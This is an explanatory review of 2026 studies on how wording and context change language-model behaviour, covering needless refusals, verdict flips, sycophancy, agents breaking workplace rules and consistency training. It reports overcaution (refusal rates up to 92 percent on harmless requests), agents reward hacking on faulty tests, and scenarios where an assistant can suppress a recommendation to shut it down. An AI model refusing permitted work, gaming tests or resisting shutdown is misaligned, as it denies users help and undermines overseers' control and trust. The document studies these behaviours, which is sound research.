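In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On XSTest, an older set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, no model wrote refusals to more than 2.8 percent of them. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, the models' rates ranged from 15 to 45 percent.

Jordan then repeated every refused prompt four more times, except the openly harmful ones. The share of these prompts that received both refusals and answers ranged from 1.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By this count, needless refusals usually persist when the prompt is repeated. They look more like an effect of the smoothing that makes a model refuse every beekeeper than like borderline decisions. But the count includes only replies on which both judges agreed, and their disagreements were concentrated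 on borderline replies. Other defensible counting rules give figures from 1.1 to 29 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the language model. The filter stopped 794 of the 7,664 prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Rewording a request may therefore change the filter's decision, the model's, or both.

Weidener and colleagues tested whether models change their response when they should. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set poses the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. In May 2026, Grok 4.20 refused 3 percent of the harmless requests and 82 percent of those in the most dangerous group. Kimi K2.6 refused 92 percent of the harmless requests and 95 percent of the most dangerous ones. Kimi would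 probably score as very stable on a paraphrase test, even though it refuses harmless requests almost as often as the most dangerous ones.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77 percent of the harmless requests, up from 33 percent for Opus 4.6. Across 703 matched runs, 112 changed from no refusal to refusal and only one changed the other way. We would expect this one-sided pattern if the threshold had moved while the scores stayed roughly the same. Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals of Anthropic's models largely to filtering outside the model, so it may have been the filter's threshold that moved.

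Models can also respond too weakly to a relevant fact. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that, in cases requiring no dangerous knowledge, models helped users get around a rule 7 percent of the time when the rule was legitimate and 40 percent of the time when it was unjust, absurd or otherwise illegitimate.

### When users say who they are

Several experiments found that models were more likely to refuse when users stated their profession or purpose. We might expect the reverse if models refuse because they can't tell honest users from dishonest ones.

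Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, gave four small open models 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime. Adding "I am a defense lawyer" or a claim to work for a supreme court significantly raised refusals in three of the models, and other phrasings gave similar results. The fourth, Qwen 3 8B, almost never refused with or without the claim.

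In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8 percent of the requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6 percent of the others. When the researchers removed the mention of authorization from those requests, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent.

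Results for newer models are less clear. When Weidener and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, its refusals of harmless requests rose from 25 to 37 out of 60. But the 60 replies came from only 12 prompts, so changed responses to just three prompts could account for the increase. Jordan wrote pairs of requests that differed only in whether the public or the user would benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the two versions at similar rates, 75 percent when the public would benefit and 77 percent when the user would. The refusal rate differed within 32 of the 88 pairs, about equally often in each direction, but each version was run only four times, so chance explains at least some of these differences.

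It can be rational for a model to refuse more often after a user claims authority. If 2 percent of honest users and 6 percent of dishonest ones make such a claim, it triples the odds that the user is dishonest. But this explanation applies only when the right response depends on who is asking. In one experiment, Kucherenko and colleagues asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of published Swiss court judgments, which is harmless whoever asks. In English, the supreme-court claim still raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals from 19 to 69 percent.

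The language of the request mattered too. On the harmless prompts, the claim multiplied the refusals of Apertus, a Swiss model, by about 16 in French but only by two in German. The claim presumably gives the same information about the user in both languages, so the difference more likely comes from what the model learned about the wording. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that harmless prompts on these subjects lie near the refusal boundary and that the claim pushes them across. That would support the prediction about small margins, but they did not measure the margins. The margins can't be inferred from a low refusal rate, since in French Apertus had a quarter as many refusals as Gemma 4 E4B without the claim but twice as many with it.

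### Can models see the intent?

The prediction about hidden facts applies only if the prompt barely shows the fact that matters. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested this on eight models with 270 research scenarios. Each scenario has a harmless request and four requests for help with misconduct, ranging from blatant to well disguised. A disguised request might ask for a more concise methods section that leaves out the use of synthetic images.

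When the researchers asked whether fulfilling the best-disguised requests would involve misconduct, the models answered yes for 91 percent of them, but they refused only 33 percent when sent the requests themselves. The models also answered yes for about a quarter of the harmless requests, but their answers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones much better than their refusals did. The questions and the requests were in separate conversations, so this doesn't show that a model recognized the misconduct while helping with it.

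As shown earlier, the two error rates must add up to at least the overlap between the groups. For the best-disguised requests, the models' rates of wrongly helping and wrongly refusing were 67 percent and 2 percent, a total of 69 percent. When an added instruction told the models to assess each request for misconduct before responding, the total fell to 30 percent. The overlap between such requests therefore can't be much more than 30 percent, and hidden intent can't account for the other 39 points of the original error. Real users may reveal less than these test prompts do.

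The visibility of the misconduct still had some effect. Rewriting 32 requests to state the facts that the user wanted to conceal raised refusals from 49 to 65 percent, and stating the user's personal motive in 39 other requests raised them from 55 to 63 percent. Asking the model whether an action was acceptable, instead of asking it to carry out the action, raised refusals much more, from 52 to 88 percent. That is a different request, so the change is not a flip under valid rewording, but it shows how much the form of a request can matter when the misconduct stays the same.

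### Trigger wording

A simpler explanation is that models learn to refuse wording that appeared in their safety training, even when the wording is harmless. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by training small models to refuse harmful requests. They then removed the harmful part of each training request. For instance, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. In one experiment, a model whose training also included ordinary harmless requests refused 71 percent of these harmless versions, up from 4 percent before training.

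The researchers then paraphrased the harmless versions in three steps, making them less similar to the training requests each time. The refusal rate fell to 71, 64 and then 45 percent. This supports the explanation, although the last step also dropped details such as the filing cabinet, which made the requests vaguer as well as less familiar.

Individual keywords are not enough to explain refusals. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the others. These rates and the overall refusal rate of 12.2 percent imply that only about one request in 20 contained such a word, and that those requests account for about an eighth of all refusals. A classifier that used only these words and mentions of authorization ranked a refused request above an answered one 57 percent of the time, compared with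 50 percent for guessing. A classifier that used embeddings of the whole request did so 83 percent of the time. If triggers explain most refusals, they must include phrasing and subject matter as well as single words.

The trigger explanation is compatible with the prediction about small margins, since a trigger can shift the score and the margin then determines whether the response flips. It competes more directly with the prediction about hidden facts, since extra training data should correct a false trigger but not make up for missing information about the user. When Xue and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on refusals and about 22,000 ordinary requests, it refused 96 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. When they replaced the ordinary requests with 248 harmless ones modeled on the triggers, it refused 1 percent. The same change reduced refusals from nearly 100 to 59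 percent on a difficult set of harmless prompts that look risky.

Most of the needless refusals in this experiment therefore came from a distinction that the training data had left out. As needless refusals fell, the model's compliance with harmful requests on one test rose from 1.4 to 8 percent. Xue and colleagues used a model that had already been modified to remove its refusals, so the proportions may be quite different in a commercial chatbot.

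## Moral judgments, answers under challenge and the conduct of agents

The theory makes predictions about any behavior with a threshold, so they should also hold when a model assigns blame in a quarrel, defends an answer or follows a workplace rule. These behaviors are harder to assess than refusals because a change in the prompt often carries some information, and a model that responds may be reasoning about that information or merely reacting to the wording.

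### Verdicts on everyday quarrels

In the largest experiment on moral judgment, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked four models who was at fault and allowed five answers: the narrator, the other party, everyone, no one, or that more information was needed. They had each model judge each post three times and used its most common verdict as the reference.

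Another model then rewrote every post in 11 ways, and the four models judged each version once, which gave 129,156 judgments. Three rewrites were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Six added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two changed the viewpoint. One retold the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed the forum's slang. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the reference.

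| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Surface edits | Persuasive remarks | Change of viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Surface edits probably changed some verdicts, though not many. The researchers conclude that the flips after these edits are largely within the noise of repeated runs, but the first column overstates that noise for this comparison. It includes a dilemma if any of three verdicts differs, while the other columns compare one new verdict with the majority. If a model's verdicts on a post vary between two options, one more run on the same post would disagree with the majority at only a third to two thirds of the first column's rate, or about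 3 to 6 percent of the time on average. For DeepSeek V3, noise could explain all the flips.

### Does hesitation predict a flip?

This experiment is the most direct test so far of the prediction about small margins, because it measures a model's uncertainty on one wording and counts flips on others. For 200 of the dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 verdicts from each model on the original post and calculated their entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the verdicts agree and 1 means they are spread evenly over the five options. The correlations between uncertainty and flips reported in the abstract range from 0.37 to 0.71. A stricter analysis measures uncertainty on 14 of the runs and counts flips against the remaining one, and its correlations range from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. On the fitted curves, the chance of a flip rises from 15 to 25 percent at an entropy of 0.05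 to between 35 and 55 percent at 0.4.

High-entropy verdicts flipped about twice as often as low-entropy ones, as the theory predicts. But much of this difference would appear even if the posts were not rewritten. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds, for example, to a 65–35 split between two verdicts, and two runs on the same post would disagree about 45 percent of the time. At an entropy of 0.05, they would disagree about 3 percent of the time. Rewriting therefore raised the flip rate by about 12 to 22 percentage points where entropy was low, but did not clearly raise it where entropy was high.

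That doesn't refute the prediction. A verdict that is already nearly evenly split can't flip much more often, however much its score changes. Near-unanimity also doesn't reliably indicate a large margin here, because the models ran at temperature 0.4, which exaggerates any lead. Two verdicts with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at temperature 1 would have 97 and 3 percent at 0.4. A better test would read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from a few samples.

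The differences in flip rate between verdicts offer some further support. Verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped least often, at 8.9 percent, and those that blamed no one flipped most often, although the paper gives both 30 and 54 percent as their rate.

### Why the margin is not enough

According to the abstract, the verdicts on 37.9 percent of the dilemmas stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed. The prediction about margins assumed that most valid rewordings shift the score by similar, modest amounts. If that were true, a verdict that stayed the same under three surface edits would usually stay the same under a change of viewpoint too.

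By the flip-rate formula, if viewpoint changes cause three times as many flips as surface edits, they shift the score about three times as far on average. To predict whether a verdict will survive, one therefore needs to know the margin and also how far, and in which direction, each kind of rewording moves the score. The retellings fairly consistently moved verdicts away from blaming one party and toward blaming everyone or no one.

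A retelling is less clearly a valid change. A first-person account comes from someone with an interest in the verdict, while a neutral third-person account might come from a bystander, so a judge could reasonably trust the third-person account more. The text gives little evidence of whether the narrator is honest. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their retellings can subtly change how much agency or intent a person seems to have.

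The retellings also came with different instructions. For the original posts, the models had to judge whether the narrator was "the asshole", but for the retellings they had to judge who was at fault, using labels with different names. The 24.3 percent therefore measures the combined effect of viewpoint and instructions.

Changing the instructions alone can change many verdicts. In a further test on 1,200 posts and rewrites, the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions, slightly reworded, into the system message, where developers usually put them. On average, any two of these structured formats produced the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time. On unmodified posts, each of the two changes flipped about 23 percent of verdicts. Verdicts on ordinary posts probably flip less often, because the sample contained equal numbers of the four verdicts,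 while 56 percent of verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party, and those are the most stable.

When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, 55 percent of the verdicts changed. But another model had to infer these verdicts from free-form advice, and it agreed with human raters only about half the time.

Letting a model reason at length before answering made its verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 67.8 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 69.2 percent with it. For DeepSeek's two versions of the same base model, the figures were 58.6 and 61.3 percent. A scratchpad makes PARITY easier because it divides the task into small steps with definite answers, but there are no such steps in deciding who behaved worse in a quarrel.

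### Stories that should not matter

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed irrelevant short stories or pictures before moral questions. They used 60 of these distractors, divided equally among pleasant ones (such as a story about a picnic), neutral ones (getting ready for work) and unpleasant ones (a foul smell). They read the probabilities of the possible answers directly, so their results show how far the probabilities moved even when the favored answer stayed the same.

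In 680 ambiguous dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide, the stories changed the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The changes were usually smaller in 687 clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

This fits the prediction about margins, but the same pattern would appear if every score shifted by the same amount. On the logistic curve used earlier, a shift of 0.5 raises a probability of 50 percent to 62 percent, but raises one of 95 percent only to 97 percent.

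The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose probability of choosing the right action in clear cases fell by about 30 points after unpleasant stories. Most of this fall came from having any story before the question, since no model's probability in the same test was more than 9 points lower after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones.

In a test on 500 everyday situations, the mood of the story mattered more. Unpleasant stories raised Gemma-3-4B's probability of calling an action wrong by 48 percentage points compared with no story, and by 53 compared with neutral stories.

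Shaw and colleagues concede that calling the stories irrelevant is itself a judgment. In one chain of reasoning, Qwen3-4B took a story about an untidy roommate as a sign that the user might be in a bad mood. That inference would be sensible if the task were to predict what the user will do, but the task was to choose an action. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two models. Most of the models had 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the effects on GPT-4.1 were smaller, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest current models.

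### Correct answers under challenge

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested whether models keep a correct answer after reading an argument against it. They used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 school and professional subjects. They first told a model to argue for a wrong option in one to ten sentences. The model then answered the question normally in a new conversation. If its answer was correct, they showed it the argument and asked again.

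Models abandoned between 17.5 percent (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3 percent (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4 percent. The length of the argument made little difference on average, as one-sentence arguments changed 48.4 percent of answers and ten-sentence arguments changed 50.2 percent.

A counterargument is a large change in the text, and it is valid only in the narrow sense that the right answer stays the same. An argument is also evidence, which a model that isn't certain should take into account. Suppose people challenge 20 percent of a model's right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. If the model gave an answer a 90 percent probability of being right, it should lower that to 69 percent after a challenge and keep the answer. If it started at 60 percent, it should drop to 27 percent, and changing the answer is reasonable. A flip rate of 97 percent is hard to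 defend on these grounds, but one of 20 percent might not be a fault.

The design can't settle this, because it includes only questions that the model first answered correctly. Every changed answer is therefore an error, and a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test whether the models would accept a sound argument against a wrong answer. They also turned off extended reasoning, which might have helped the models find the flaw in an argument.

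A narrower comparison is more informative about wording. The researchers presented the same arguments with an added note that the model itself had written them in an earlier session. This raised the flip rate by 7.1 points on average, and from 64 to 83 percent for Qwen3.5-4B. Llama-3.1-8B's rate moved by only half a point, since the model already abandoned nearly every answer without the note. But Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.1 both started at about 23 percent, and the note added 0.9 points for one and 7.0 for the other, so the same sentence can evidently shift two models by different amounts.

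Other results fit the prediction about margins. Models abandoned answers more often when they had hedged them at first. They changed 81 percent of their answers about moral disputes and 21 percent of those about elementary mathematics, where a model can check an argument by redoing the calculation.

### What makes an agent break a rule

The broadest evidence on agents comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, collecting 628,653 runs. In one workplace, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends shutting the assistant down.

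The researchers varied 12 factors independently. Six, which they call strategic, affect what a goal-driven system would gain by misbehaving. Examples are a threat to replace the system and a conflict between its goals and those of its users. The other six, called non-strategic, include general instructions about conduct, the date and the amount of irrelevant material.

The analysis treats each factor as adding a fixed amount to a score, then converts the total to a probability with the logistic curve. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the research, reports that goal instructions and goal conflict each multiplied the odds of misbehavior by roughly 1.5. Each of these two factors therefore adds about 0.41 to the score, which would raise a misbehavior rate of 10 percent to about 14 percent, or 50 percent to 60 percent.

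Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation, and for between 30 and 70 percent in most models. The most influential non-strategic factors were explicit instructions, either to avoid actions that humans would disapprove of or to act with greater or lesser independence. A model should respond to such instructions, so these figures don't show that trivial details matter as much as incentives.

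Details that should be irrelevant had less consistent effects. Changing the name of the tag around the model's reasoning had very little effect. Extra filler increased misbehavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. UK AISI acknowledges that a different choice of factors might have given a different split.

These results are evidence against the idea that agents behave mostly erratically. When goal instructions or goal conflict had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92 percent of the time. But the analysis estimates average effects, so it could miss abrupt changes in behavior between particular prompts.

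The workplaces were also unusual. The first versions typically produced no misbehavior, so Järviniemi and colleagues modified them until some appeared. These modifications bring cases closer to the threshold for misbehavior, where the same shift changes more decisions than it would in ordinary use.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports much larger shifts. It describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, four fifths of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated.

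When lone agents were told in a single sentence that the system labels a submission "accepted" if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated among agents in teams who were not given that sentence and saw an empty record of their teammates' work. The two groups also differ in whether the agent belonged to a team, but lone agents without the sentence rarely cheated either. The difference is a shift of about 2.5 in the score, six times the effect of goal conflict in the simulated workplaces, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

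Ninety-four percent of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid kept the cheat identical but added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent.

The rule against cheating was the same in every condition, so the right behavior was too. By that standard these are valid changes, and the agents' honesty was fragile, though not in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

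The changes were meaningful, and Vaid considers two explanations for their effect. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or they may learn a working method from it. The sentence about acceptance contained no method, so its effect supports the first explanation. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, which supports the second. Disapproval did not stop the copying. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat.

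In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Some agents had one neighbor that the experimenter had set up to cheat. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, and 2 percent of the others did. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Each agent that starts cheating changes the input of its neighbors, much as one changed token changes the rest of a reply. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the outcome also depended heavily on the task.

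### Incentives or wording?

A rival explanation is that the model works out what it stands to gain or lose, and that these shifts are responses to changed incentives rather than instability. Researchers have to vary incentives and wording separately to compare the two explanations.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, did this with 12 models acting as purchasing assistants. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The table shows how often four of the models chose a certified supplier.

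| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

Gemini 3 Flash may have broken the rule so often under the small fine because mentioning a fine led it to weigh the rule as a cost rather than obey it. The fine was $2,400 and the prompt described an audit as unlikely, so breaking the rule would save money on average. But a model that only compared costs would also have broken the rule when the prompt mentioned no fine, unless it assumed a larger, unstated penalty.

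Grok 4.1 Fast ignored the fine but responded to the neutral wording. This isn't clearly a valid change, because the neutral sentence quoted in the paper announces a regulation on purchases over $1,000 without stating what the regulation requires.

The models rarely overlooked the rule. Okamoto and colleagues found that the model mentioned it in its stated reasoning in 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations. This favors the incentive account, although stated reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision.

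Another result counts against that account. A system that cares about consequences should misbehave less when misbehavior can't succeed, but Järviniemi and colleagues found little difference. They caution that their cues were subtle and that the models may not have understood them as intended.

### Does the model suspect a test?

A model might also behave differently because it recognizes that a situation is artificial. Two prompts that describe the same problem could then get different responses because one looks more like a test.

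There is some evidence for this. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research linking models' spontaneous remarks about being tested to more frequent refusals. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed a model's compliance with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would not be reliable.

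This suspicion makes the evidence from the simulated workplaces harder to interpret, since recent Claude models often remarked there that they might be in a test. Adding a goal conflict at most doubled the odds of such remarks, less than the researchers expected.

*Value Leakage* (2026) describes a more direct check, on a task where models' own values biased their answers. The researchers began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation. They reasoned that the note would have no effect if an unspoken suspicion of being evaluated already caused the bias, and they took the results as evidence against that explanation. This evidence is limited because a model that is told it is being evaluated may react more strongly than one that only suspects it.

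### What would tell the accounts apart

A perfectly strategic agent would also change its behavior suddenly, so a sudden jump does not by itself favor the fragility account. If breaking a rule saves $2,400 and the fine is $4,800, the break-even point is a 50 percent chance of an audit. An agent that only compares costs will break the rule at 49 percent and obey it at 51. If the saving rises to $3,600 and the fine stays the same, the incentive account predicts that the jump will move to 75 percent. An agent that was reacting to the phrase "fifty percent" would have no reason to change where it jumps.

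Repeating the same prompt also helps. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and variance, or inconsistency. But pooling runs across different wordings can hide where the inconsistency comes from. Suppose one agent breaks a rule in 20 percent of runs under every wording, while another always breaks it under two wordings out of ten and never under the rest. Their pooled bias and variance are identical. Repeating each wording separately would show that the first agent varies from run to run and the second only with the wording.

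To test whether the second agent is strategic, researchers could combine several incentives with many paraphrases and add control sentences of similar length unrelated to the incentives. If the agent reasons about incentives, a larger gain should shift its behavior in the same direction under every paraphrase, and the effect should disappear when the forbidden action can't work. If it suspects a test, its behavior should depend on how artificial the scenario looks, even when the incentives stay fixed. If its behavior is fragile, the control sentences should also flip decisions, mostly those with small margins.

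These accounts can all be true of the same agent, since an incentive or a hint that it is being tested may push a borderline decision over the threshold.

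## Ways to make behavior steadier, and what they cost

Developers can try to make a model steadier by training it to give similar answers with and without an irrelevant detail, correcting its scores afterwards, limiting how sharply its output can change with its input, or averaging its answers over variations of a prompt. These are all forms of regularization, but unlike the penalty for departing from the starting model, they act directly on how the output depends on the input.

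The theory predicts that these remedies will have a drawback. A remedy that treats relevant and irrelevant changes alike should weaken the response to both, just as the strongest penalty in the two-equation example removed the difference between u and v.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Language models tend to agree with users even when they are wrong, which is called sycophancy. *Position* (2026) treats it as a failure of invariance, since a user's hopes should not change the answer to a factual question. Consistency training penalizes such changes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two versions of this training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

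One version matches outputs. The model first answers a plain question, and its answer becomes the target y. The researchers then add a cue, such as a remark that the user prefers a wrong option, and train the model to give the same answer anyway. Training minimizes

−ln P(y | prompt with cue),

so the model pays a penalty whenever the cue makes its original answer less likely.

The other version matches activations, the numbers inside the network. It minimizes the average of

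‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

where h stands for the activations and h₀ for those of the model before training. The average covers every layer but only the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share, because training on all the tokens was unstable.

Both versions reduced sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, resisted 68 percent of wrong suggestions before training and about 80 percent after either version. Its accuracy rose from 81 percent to 82 or 83. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted 86 percent of wrong suggestions. Matching outputs raised that to 89 percent and lowered its accuracy by about one point. But the accuracy test contained no suggestions, so it could not show whether the models had stopped using correct ones.

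The researchers also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text that gets a model to answer it, such as a role-playing scenario. The table shows how often two models answered harmful requests wrapped this way (from a test called ClearHarm) and harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks (from WildJailbreak).

| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
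|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching activations | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching outputs | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, matching activations | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, matching outputs | 11.0% | 89.4% |

Matching outputs stopped more jailbreaks but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The model may have learned to refuse more often because Irpan and colleagues trained it only on harmful requests that it refused in their plain form, so the target was always a refusal. This explanation is simpler than the predicted trade-off, though the result fits both. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce the needless refusals, as it did when Xue and colleagues trained a model on harmless requests based on refusal triggers.

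### Matching only the behavior that matters

Matching whole replies can also remove information that helps people monitor a model's reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers may mention the cue, but the reply to the plain prompt never does, so training on that reply penalizes mentioning the cue as well as being influenced by it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained this way mentioned the cue much less often even when it still changed their answers.

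Their alternative, rate matching, penalizes only a difference in how often the model follows the cue. It samples many replies to each prompt and rewards each one by

−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where p is the share of replies that choose the suggested answer when the cue is present, p₀ is the share without the cue, and T is 1 if this reply chooses that answer and 0 otherwise. If p is 40 percent and p₀ is 5 percent, a reply that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns 0.14. When the two rates are equal, every reply earns zero, whatever else it contains.

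Rate matching reduced the influence of the trained cue less than output matching did, but it largely preserved the models' mentions of cues. It needed 64 training questions instead of 2,048. However, it took more computing and sampled 128 replies to each of two versions of every question, for a total of 16,384 replies.

### Good suggestions and bad ones

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested the trade-off most directly in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small open models with four methods. Three matched outputs, activations or rates, and the fourth matched attention patterns. They then took questions that the models answered wrongly without a suggestion, and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one.

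Before training, the models followed both right and wrong suggestions more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often. Depending on the method, the drop for right suggestions was anywhere from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. The training made the models less responsive to suggestions in general, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

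This supports the prediction, though the cause may be missing information and not just the penalty. The suggestions came without evidence and the models did not know the answers, so they had little basis for treating right suggestions differently from wrong ones, like a chatbot that receives the same prompt from a locksmith and a burglar. Gupta and colleagues also tried output-matching targets that took into account whether the suggestion was right. This mostly weakened the training's effect on wrong suggestions instead of making the models selective, as we would expect if they couldn't tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

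Whether the loss matters depends on how often users' suggestions are right. Suppose a model gets 40 percent of a set of questions right by itself. If the suggestions are right 70 percent of the time, the model scores 30 points lower by ignoring them than by always following them. If they are right only 20 percent of the time, it scores 20 points higher by ignoring them.

### Making bad behavior consistent

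A penalty on variation is zero for any model that always responds the same way, including one that is always wrong. Africa and Mani tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). They trained models to misbehave, then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

Matching activations reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, by an average of 55 percentage points. But it increased sycophancy by an average of 19 points, and sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. Matching outputs reduced reward hacking by 49 points and increased sycophancy by 10, although sycophancy fell in 35 percent of those runs.

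Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Google DeepMind's results to the answers used as training targets. Irpan and colleagues started from models that usually behaved well on plain prompts, whereas the sycophantic models often behaved badly even on those, so training taught them to copy their own bad answers. Across the training methods, the increase in sycophancy was large in models without earlier instruction training and close to zero in those with it.

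Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes behaviors that vary easily and strengthens stable ones. This would fit regularization theory, but their evidence for the difference in stability is indirect. They found that the responses of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed more in the reward-hacking task than in the sycophancy task. This is variation between models, but their explanation depends on variation between prompts.

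### Correcting the shift caused by formatting

Formatting changes can affect a model's answers even when they don't change the meaning. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, observe that such changes often shift a score in the same direction on average, so they estimate this average shift and subtract it.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above 0, and two prompts in a plain layout have scores of 1 and −1. A new layout lowers both scores by 1.5, to −0.5 and −2.5, so the first answer changes to "no". Adding 1.5 to every score corrects the first answer in the new layout. But it also raises the scores in the plain layout to 2.5 and 0.5, so the second answer there wrongly becomes "yes".

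A more flexible correction avoids some of this damage by depending on the input. Zhou and colleagues use the model's internal features to predict how far each score has shifted. They fit this correction by ridge regression, which is Tikhonov's method applied to a linear formula. Fitting it requires plain and altered versions of the same prompts but no correct answers.

The correction was tested on classification tasks where the models did well on plain prompts and worse on altered ones. The text changes were typing errors, invisible characters and added markup. The table shows averages across tasks.

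| Model and type of change | Accuracy lost to the change | Share of that loss recovered | Accuracy lost on plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, format | 17.9% | 93% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B, format | 16.7% | 68% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, format | 26.2% | 20% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B, text | 2.8% | 55% | 1.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B, text | 26.9% | 51% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text | 21.3% | 66% | 16.4% |

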